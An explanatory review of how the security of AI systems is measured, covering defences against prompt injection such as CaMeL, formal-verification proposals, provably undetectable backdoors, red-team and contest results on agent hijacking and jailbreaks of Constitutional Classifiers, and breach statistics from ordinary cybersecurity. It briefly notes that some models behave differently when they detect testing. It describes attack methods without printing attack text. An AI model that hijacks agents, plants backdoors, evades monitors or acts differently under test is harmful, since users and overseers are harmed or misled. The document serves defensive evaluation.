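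Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a remedy: agents pass instructions and data to each other through separate channels, and the interpreter enforces the separation. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attack attempts per model. Attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. No attacks succeeded with separate channels.

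One of the models, GPT-5.5, also scored zero without CaMeL protection. A customer who saw only the scores couldn't tell that system from the redesigned one. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still hijack the unprotected model. The redesigned system has an argument for why hidden text can't add new steps, which also applies to attacks outside the benchmark. To rely on this argument, an outsider would have to check that the interpreter enforces the separation.

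Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect, since they normally look at the screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker can't add a branch but can steer the agent into an existing one, for example by putting a fake cookie notice in an advertisement so that the agent clicks on it. Rules about data help less here, because the same click could log a user in or delete a file.

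Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the model's plan before anything runs. Their software turns the plan into a diagram of possible states and tests it against rules that cover the whole task, such as a ban on disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If the plan breaks a rule, the software shows the model how, so the model can repair it. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it considers impossible paths through loops.

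### Guaranteed safe AI

CaMeL's guarantee covers the steps that software takes, whereas Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about the resulting effects on the world. They argue that testing can't provide the high confidence society expects of aircraft or nuclear plants, and propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

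For a controller in a heating plant, the specification might be that the water never exceeds 90°C. The world model would describe how the valves and burners change the temperature, and the verifier would show that no command the controller can give would heat the water above that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model and the specification by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 1, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited all of it, and at level 4, there is a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, at level 1, to a complete description of everything people want, at level 7. Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against "harmful" advice from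 a chatbot would be much harder to formalise.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a 0.1% chance of error per step and 1,000 steps, that guaranteed minimum is only about 37%, even if the proof is flawless.

Critics doubt that anyone can show the world model and specification to be right. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach shifts the problem without solving it, and would rather spend the time working out directly what might go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the onboard software,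 but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model can be incomplete and still support a sound guarantee, provided it errs on the side of caution. For example, a model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof can rely on it and doesn't need the exact temperature. Monitors can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. Every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, but in Guaranteed Safe AI they are at least written down for others to inspect.

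The example of dangerous DNA shows where the two sides disagree. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. The reply proposes a narrower test of whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. Refusing every sequence that fails this test would also block some useful gene therapies, a tradeoff that comes with caution. However, Dickson also mentions that someone could insert harmful DNA directly into a cell with gene-editing tools. A test for viral entry would not rule that out, because even a cautious test protects only against the routes to harm that its model includes.

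Defenders of mathematical proof have a good case for systems whose behaviour scientists understand well. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists electrical grids and supply chains as suitable, but accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Even for a grid, someone has to take measurements to check whether the cautious limits in the model hold, so proof still depends partly on testing.

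### Cheaper proofs

AI systems can now write long proofs in formal languages, and a small program can check every step. The checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so people don't have to trust the AI. This could make proof practical for much more software, since the work of writing proofs used to grow steeply with the size of the system. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, cites an earlier US project in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained red teaming on real machines such as a manned helicopter. The British programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for this kind of verification, and is starting with cybersecurity.

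Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to decide which claim to prove. As the proofs multiply, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must therefore audit carefully. A comment on Dickson's essay gives an example. A programmer can prove that a program is free of a common kind of memory error, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program might still send a series of ordinary requests that sets off an unknown bug in someone else's database. To prove that it won't, the programmer would first have to specify every way the program could harm other systems.

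AI can also help check a specification, for instance by finding cases that it permits but its writers would not want. People still have to decide whether each case is acceptable. A proof that no customer can open another customer's records through a bank's chatbot is useful, but it won't stop the chatbot from giving a customer the wrong repayment date.

Customers must also know that the proof applies to the system they are using. Dickson notes that someone talking to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the system in the proof. Cryptographic methods could link the proof to the running system, but they require hardware that the customer can trust. Ammann treats this as an open problem, along with how to let outsiders check a proof without revealing the developer's secrets.

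### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A customer who buys a trained model also has to consider whether the supplier tampered with it, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret change the model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well in the bank's tests, but the company can sell applicants instructions for a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

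Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier changes its answer if the input contains a hidden valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. To find an input on which the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for a good scheme. Even someone who has seen several working inputs can't make another. The guarantee assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs, so inspecting the classifier's code might still reveal the backdoor.

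Their second result is stronger but covers only two simple types of model. A tester who examines the weights and the training data still can't efficiently tell a tampered model from an untampered one. The supplier follows the normal training method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. For one type of model, the proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it assumes that no efficient program can find a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network. If someone found an efficient method for either problem, the guarantee for that type of model would fail. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the result for large language models, and they think that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably be detectable.

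The result also limits certificates of robustness. If a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, a supplier with an undetectable backdoor for that method could instead deliver a classifier that can be fooled by a small change to any input. No efficient check of the finished classifier could distinguish it from a robust one.

Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input, can mask the secret change if the customer knows how large that change can be. But a supplier who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a backdoor that requires a larger change. Brief retraining doesn't reliably help, since the signature backdoors can survive it. The customer could instead demand proof that the supplier carried out the agreed training correctly, using random numbers the customer provided. That makes training considerably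 more expensive, and it works only if the supplier contributes nothing but computing power. If the supplier also provides the expertise, the problem is much harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave it open.

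## Experiments on defended AI systems under weak and strong attack

Few AI systems in use today come with a proof of their security, so most of the evidence about their security comes from attacking them, and the results depend heavily on who attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, reports tests of an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest previously known attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, while the best new attack, which red teamers at CAISI and UK AISI wrote specifically for this model, hijacked the same agent in 81%.

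The red teamers worked in AgentDojo, the benchmark that researchers also used to test CaMeL. They developed their attacks on a random selection of its office tasks and measured success on other office tasks they had held out, so the 81% doesn't come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other settings, which the team had not written them for.

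CAISI then examined five malicious tasks separately. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts at each task raised the average to 80%. Success varied widely by task. Attackers could often make the agent download and run a malicious program, but seldom made it complete a long sequence of actions ending in a ransom demand for the user's files. Both would do serious damage, so the average is a poor measure of the risk.

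### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated this kind of comparison on 12 defences developed by other researchers and companies. Some of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt. Others train the model on examples of attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or run a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

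The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used three kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and adapted it. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two defences that rely on extra instructions had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but adapted attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters failed against 71% of attacks.

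Secrecy helped one defence a little. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about its hidden check and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues obtained these results by giving the attacker generous resources. They placed no tight limit on computing power, and their search program had access to the filter's confidence score for each verdict, which real attackers often lack. They tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how hard that was. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences. They still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

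The experiments show that a low attack success rate is of little use to a customer if the vendor measured it with a fixed set of known attacks. Nearly all of these defences had low rates on such tests, but almost all failed under stronger attacks. A high rate is more informative, because a product that fails against attacks anyone can download will probably also fail against a determined attacker.

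### One contest, several success rates

Public contests attract far more attackers than a laboratory can hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and services, trying to make them leak private data or take forbidden actions. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts.

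Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. A vendor could truthfully quote that rate or either of two higher ones. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%, and the rate per scenario was 100%, because every model failed at least once in every scenario it faced.

Instructions hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A rate measured on a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed against the same model once it reads a company's email. The organisers later selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one try per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models, including some that had not been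 in the contest.

In a second contest, the one in which participants hijacked all 13 frontier models, the measured success rates depended heavily on how success was defined. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the second condition.

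Even the 0.5% leaves room for concern, because attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Under the rules, attackers could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they had only one turn to cause it. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks of that kind, and warn against using them to measure how secure a model is in real deployments. The comparison between models is more dependable because participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout. The ranking can therefore help a customer choose between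 two models, even if neither model's rate predicts what will happen when the customer uses it.

The contest also showed that the developer of a strong model could report an attack success rate of zero by testing it only with attacks that had worked on a weak one. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on other models, none of those collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model.

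### A defence that became harder to break

The record of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is more encouraging. These are AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers train them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, and can extend the list when a new danger appears.

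Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

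Those attacks were fixed in advance, so the 4.4% has the same weakness as the low rates for the 12 published defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test with human attackers. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400) attacking an earlier prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports contained one, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give to count.

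The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so it was not usable as a product. The improved classifiers refused far less, but the paid attackers had not targeted them. The software developer Simon Willison also criticised the goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. In nine reports, attackers got answers to more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues chose the strict goal because someone without scientific training would need reliable help at many steps to make a weapon. That reasoning is sound for weapons but wouldn't suit a bank, where a single leaked account is already a failure.

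In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had made the task easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated suspicious accounts and closed gaps.

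In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare this first design with three successors. They count a flaw as serious if a single attack method gets the defended model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attack attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
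|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One check that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first, stronger check if suspicious | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final design, which also uses the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, and the one serious flaw they discovered took 30 hours to find. The final design needs less than 4% of the extra computing that the first design needs. This is good evidence that a developer can make attacks take much more work without refusing many harmless requests or using much extra computing.

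The evidence that the final design is more secure than the first is weaker than the table suggests, because it rests on a single flaw. If the two were equally secure, attackers would find about four serious flaws in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

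### Attacker effort as a measure

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. A pass/fail test would therefore give all these systems the same result, but they differed in how long experts needed to break them. For one leading model, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that yielded answers about biological misuse. For another model, released six months later, getting such answers took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort.

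Jailbreaking took far more work after those six months, but the two finished jailbreaks worked about equally well, so their success rates would not have shown that safeguards had improved. This is the main reason to measure effort instead. Unskilled attackers can also lower a success rate by adding thousands of hopeless attempts, but they don't change the time a skilled attacker needs. A company can compare hours or dollars with what an attacker stands to gain, and longer attacks give it more chances to notice and block the attacker's account.

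Figures for the effort needed to break a model's safeguards apply only to a particular kind of harm and a particular product. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) said this took about five hours for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies added that recent models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about five hours. UK AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences. Models' general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from the 2025 contest.

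In 2026, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the news site The Decoder, the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test. The jailbreak in the earlier test took seven hours, but that test used biology requests instead of hacking requests, so comparing the two times doesn't show whether safeguards have improved.

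Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence secure, in the way that good encryption is, if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. They are right when the attacker is a thief who can run the attack overnight and empty thousands of accounts in the morning. Delaying an attack is worth more when the attacker is an amateur with little patience, or when the operator is watching. UK AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can postpone when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare.

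Effort is also an imperfect measure. An expert may need seven hours to find a jailbreak, but others can copy it from a website in a minute, so the seven-hour figure describes only the first attacker's effort. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers who use such tools need to report computing costs as well as working hours.

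The estimate of the effort needed to break a system also depends on whose hours the tester counts. The person who found the flaw in Anthropic's final design took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent 1,736 hours and found only that one. The smaller figure suits a company worried about one gifted attacker, while the larger one better estimates the time a criminal group would need if it couldn't tell in advance which of its members would succeed.

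### Wrong verdicts and uneven testers

An automated scanner relies on a judge, usually another AI model, to classify each attack as a success or a failure. Srivastava and colleagues recommend evaluating the judge like any other detector, by counting the successful attacks it misses and the harmless answers it wrongly flags. Small error rates can distort the result badly when real successes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed, and the judge flags 90 of them but also 2% of the 9,900 failures, it will report 288 successes. The measured success rate is then 2.9% instead of 1%, and more than two thirds of the reported flaws don't exist.

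Judges have made such errors in practice. During the public challenge, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one of the questions. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. The problem was larger in the earlier paid programme, where Sharma and colleagues found that participants scored well mainly by exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. The attack scenarios can be faulty too, and CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them.

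Test results for the same product can also depend on the tool used. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which the performance of filters varied drastically with the style of jailbreak, and simple detectors sometimes matched or beat the most advanced ones on unfamiliar attacks. They also describe a program that generates new tests during testing and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test sets did. Nasr and colleagues compared a search program with human participants on a selection of scenarios and defences that both attempted. The program succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time. The human result combines the attempts of different people, so it doesn't show that one person would beat the program.

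Human testers vary at least as much. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people passed the first question, but only four of them passed the eighth. In the 2026 agent contest, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked with little change across several scenarios and models, and four of them each came from a single person. A company that hired ten contestants at random would probably have missed most of those four.

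Two groups can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the third design in the table. Expert red teamers outside the programme found one, though Cunningham and colleagues note that the red teamers needed substantial effort and automated tools. Both groups' reports would have been accurate, but a customer who read only the programme's report would have been too confident in the system.

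The choice of attacks can also undermine claims that AI monitors are reliable, as UK AISI described in a case study published in November 2026. In addition, some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### What a test report should disclose

Readers need details of the test to interpret a success rate or a claim that nobody broke the system. The most important detail is probably the attackers' skill. Calling them "external experts" is too vague, because a few people account for so many of the serious findings. The developer can report how it chose the testers and which comparable systems they have broken before. It could also have them attack an older version with known weaknesses. If they can't break that version, their failure to break the new one is weak evidence that it is secure.

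The budget includes working hours, the number of attempts, computing costs and any prize money. It should cover everyone who took part, including those who found nothing. If testers tried each attack only once, the report should say so, because CAISI's average attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points when it repeated attacks.

Access covers what the attackers knew and could see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who see the probabilities behind its output, and those who see only the finished text. A report should also state whether the testers knew how the defence worked, whether they received a grader's verdict, and whether the attacks were new or came from tests of other models. Readers need this information to judge whether a real attacker would have an easier or harder time than the testers did.

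The stopping rule is the condition that ended the test. If Anthropic had closed its public challenge after five days, it could have announced that hundreds of people had failed to find a universal jailbreak. Developers should set the end date or budget in advance and report every round of testing, because a developer that stops whenever the results look good will eventually have good results to publish. For the same reason, the report should also define success and give the raw counts, the judge's error rate and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

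After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but according to The Decoder, a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from verifying how well the final safeguards worked. The six-hour figure therefore describes the system before those updates, and the test produced no comparable figure for the updated one.

Replaying the original attack once is also not enough to show that a fix works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although nobody had fixed anything. If an attack works half the time, a single replay has a 50% chance of failing even without a fix, but five replays in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time. The testers also need time to look for a way around the fix.

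This invented example shows what a useful entry in such a report might look like. Four testers, all of whom had broken an earlier version, attacked the deployed agent for 160 hours, a total the developer set in advance, and used $5,000 of computing. They knew how the agent's filter worked but could not see its scores. They found two ways to make the agent send out customer data, the first after 35 hours. After the repair, both attacks failed in 50 replays each. In another 80 hours, the same team found one new attack, which the developer has not yet fixed.

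## Whether scanning and hardening reduce breaches in practice

Red-team results describe how hard a system is to break into, but a customer also wants to know whether organisations that scan and harden their systems later suffer fewer breaches. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from ordinary computer systems, such as websites, office networks and industrial controllers. For AI systems, most public evidence so far concerns experiments and attempted attacks. The scam emails and websites with hidden instructions show that criminals are trying to manipulate AI assistants, but not how often they succeed or whether they succeed less often against companies that test their systems.

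Scanning prevents a breach only if the system's owner learns of the flaw and fixes it, and an attacker would otherwise have used it. Researchers have run good experiments on how many owners fix flaws, but the evidence on whether scanning reduces breaches is much weaker.

### How many owners fix a known flaw

In early 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested what happens when researchers report flaws to thousands of website owners (*Hey, You Have a Problem*). Of the 44,790 vulnerable sites in the study, 43,865 used WordPress and had flaws that an update would remove. The other 925 were among the most visited sites in the world and had flaws specific to each site, so someone first had to develop a fix. The researchers randomly divided the sites into five groups. They reported the flaws for four of the groups, each through a different channel, and sent two reminders. They did not report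 the fifth group's flaws until the experiment was over.

After about a month, 25.8% of the WordPress sites in the notified groups were no longer vulnerable, compared with 23.3% in the control group. Many owners in the control group had installed the update, and some had abandoned WordPress or taken their sites offline. A scanning service that counted only its own clients could therefore report that a quarter of the flaws had gone within a month, even though about nine tenths of that improvement would have happened without notification. The reports made far more difference to site-specific flaws, which disappeared from 12.6% of notified sites and 2.2% of the others.

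Only 5.8% of the reports arrived successfully, so most never reached anyone who could act on them. About 40% of the owners who read one fixed the problem. Multiplying the two figures gives 2.3%, close to the 2.5-point gain on WordPress sites. *Make notifications great again*, another study of such campaigns, adds that recipients may distrust, overlook or misunderstand a warning that does arrive.

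Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, ran a similar experiment with network operators. The most effective message went directly to the operator and explained the problem in detail. Two weeks later, operators who received it were three times as likely as the control group to have acted on industrial controllers exposed to the internet, and 2.4 times as likely to have acted on a common firewall mistake. Even so, at most 18% had acted. The researchers counted an operator as having acted if even one of its vulnerable machines no longer appeared vulnerable, which could also mean that the machine had gone offline. Notices had no significant effect on a type of misconfigured server that criminals were already using to flood other networks with traffic. Repeating the notices didn't help either.

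When a company orders its own scan, the results reach someone who asked for them, so these trials probably understate what a commissioned scan achieves. But even among the operators who visited the researchers' website for more information, no more than 40% fixed the flaw. A vendor's statement that it scans every week is weak evidence of security unless the vendor also reports how many of the flaws it fixed and how quickly.

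Compulsion seems to raise the proportion of people who fix vulnerabilities. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied an internet provider that cut vulnerable customers off from normal service and asked them to fix the problem. Customers could end this quarantine themselves without proving that they had fixed anything, yet 87% did fix it. The proportion was 76% among customers who received only an email, and over half among those who heard nothing, partly because many vulnerable servers are online only briefly. The voluntary warning therefore accounted for more of the improvement than the added pressure did. Outside researchers can't restrict customers' service as an internet provider can, so the method would be hard to extend to the whole internet.

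None of these studies measured whether people who fixed their flaws suffered fewer attacks afterwards. Records of 760,935 website hijackings in 2014 and 2015 provide limited evidence. Site owners cleaned up 59.5% of the hijackings after a warning, but more than 12% of sites were attacked again within 30 days because many owners had removed the harmful pages without fixing the flaw that let the attacker in. An AI developer can make the same mistake by blocking the wording of one jailbreak without fixing the weakness it exploits.

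### Why breach statistics mislead

In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show how spending on security, or installing updates, can look harmful when breaches at firms that do a lot of security work are compared with breaches at firms that do little. This happens because attackers choose their targets, and the firms they most want to attack also tend to spend the most on defence.

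In this invented example, scanning halves the risk for banks and for shops:

| | Scanned firms | Breached | Unscanned firms | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Shops | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| All firms | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

Woods and Böhme find that security helps explain which firms attackers compromise once a study accounts for how attractive and exposed each firm is, especially if the study measures security in several ways. A reader who saw only the bottom row would instead conclude that scanning increases breaches by almost half.

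Timing can also make security work look less effective than it is, because firms often buy protection after a breach. Detection can have the same effect, because a firm that monitors its systems notices intrusions that a careless firm misses. Other errors make security work look better than it is. Firms that volunteer for a scheme may already be more careful than the rest, and a firm that has just advertised its certificate has a reason to keep a breach quiet. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so a raw comparison could be wrong in either direction.

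### A survey that corrects for timing

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues found that firms with more security precautions reported more incidents in a compulsory survey of Israeli businesses carried out in 2020 and 2021. To correct for timing, they used security instructions that the Israeli government had published in June 2017. They reasoned that firms that followed the instructions had mostly added their precautions well before the 12 months the survey asked about.

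Their analysis covers 993 firms that knew of the instructions. The 384 that said they had followed them fully had 15.8 of the survey's 20 precautions on average, and 42% of them had dealt with an incident in the past year. The others averaged 14.7 precautions, and 49% had dealt with an incident. Dividing the 7-point difference in incidents by the difference of 1.1 precautions gives a rough estimate that each extra precaution lowers the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points. The full analysis also adjusts for size, industry and use of online services. For large firms with high revenues that use cloud services, it estimates that going from 13 precautions to 18 lowers the chance of an incident from 81% to 58%.

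Six basic precautions had a large effect by themselves: strong passwords, two-factor login, prompt updates, software that its maker still supports, malware detection and encryption. For the firms most at risk, having all six reduced the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it depends on the assumption that following the instructions reduced incidents only by leading firms to take more precautions. Firms decided for themselves whether to follow them, and those that did may also have been more careful in ways the survey didn't cover. The survey also counted failed attacks as incidents if a firm had to deal with them. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm, too few for Gandal and colleagues to examine losses. They draw no conclusions about which precautions work best.

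Gandal and colleagues cite two studies of US hospitals with similar findings. Angst and colleagues found that hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. Kwon and Johnson separated investment made before a breach from investment made after one, and found that hospitals that had invested before a breach were less likely to suffer one later.

There is also some evidence that scan results are related to breach risk. According to Gandal and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2015) used misconfigurations visible from the internet, together with spam and other malicious traffic from an organisation's network, to predict which organisations would later report a data breach. An outside scan can therefore help an insurer or customer identify firms at higher risk. This finding doesn't prove that fixing the misconfigurations would prevent a breach, because they may only be a sign of a badly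 run IT department.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The most widely quoted figure in favour of basic security work comes from Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme. The scheme certifies organisations that have five protections: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of its systems. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, runs the scheme with a government department. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025.

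The benefit the government claims for the scheme has grown. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) stated that certified small and medium-sized businesses were 60% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. A year later the figure was 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. By the scheme's tenth anniversary in 2024, certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. According to NCSC, the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate.

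Insurance claims are a better measure than survey answers because they reflect losses large enough for an organisation to seek payment, but not every breach leads to a claim. Some organisations that receive insurance free with a certificate may forget they have it, whereas those that chose to buy a policy are more likely to remember. If so, certified organisations would make fewer claims even if they had just as many breaches. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how many claims it is based on and whether the two groups were similar in size and industry.

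Self-selection could account for part of the difference, though it would have to be strong to account for all of it. Suppose certification halves claims, which is roughly the effect that the six basic precautions had on incidents in the Israeli survey. For certified organisations to end up 92% less likely to claim, they would have had to be about 84% less likely to claim even without the certificate. That is a large gap, even allowing for differences between careful and careless firms. The figure is therefore some evidence that the five protections work, but it is a poor guide to how much they reduce claims.

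Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, quotes the 80% figure but did not measure breaches, on the grounds that attacks may be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. Instead, it surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the five protections guard against common threats. However, organisations without a certificate were similarly confident in their own security, and Pye Tait Consulting suspects overconfidence. A customer can therefore learn little about whether an organisation is secure from how confident it is.

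In the evaluation, 8% of organisations that held or had held a certificate said they had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, while 57% found this too difficult to judge. These organisations also thought it highly likely that they would have put the five protections in place without the scheme. If they are right, the certificate mainly shows customers security that suppliers would have had anyway, which can help customers choose a supplier but doesn't make the supplier safer.

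The evaluation also cites a laboratory study by Such and colleagues (2015), which found that the scheme's protections mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, and that none were mitigated without those protections. The share of breaches prevented could be lower, because criminals can concentrate on the remaining 1% of vulnerabilities or trick an employee into handing over a password.

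Critics of the scheme can also misuse statistics. A scheme that covers very few organisations could work perfectly for all of them and barely change the national number of attacks. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that attacks in Britain were at record highs while the government was celebrating the scheme's success, but also that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate. A study of large businesses would be more informative, because about 31% of them are covered.

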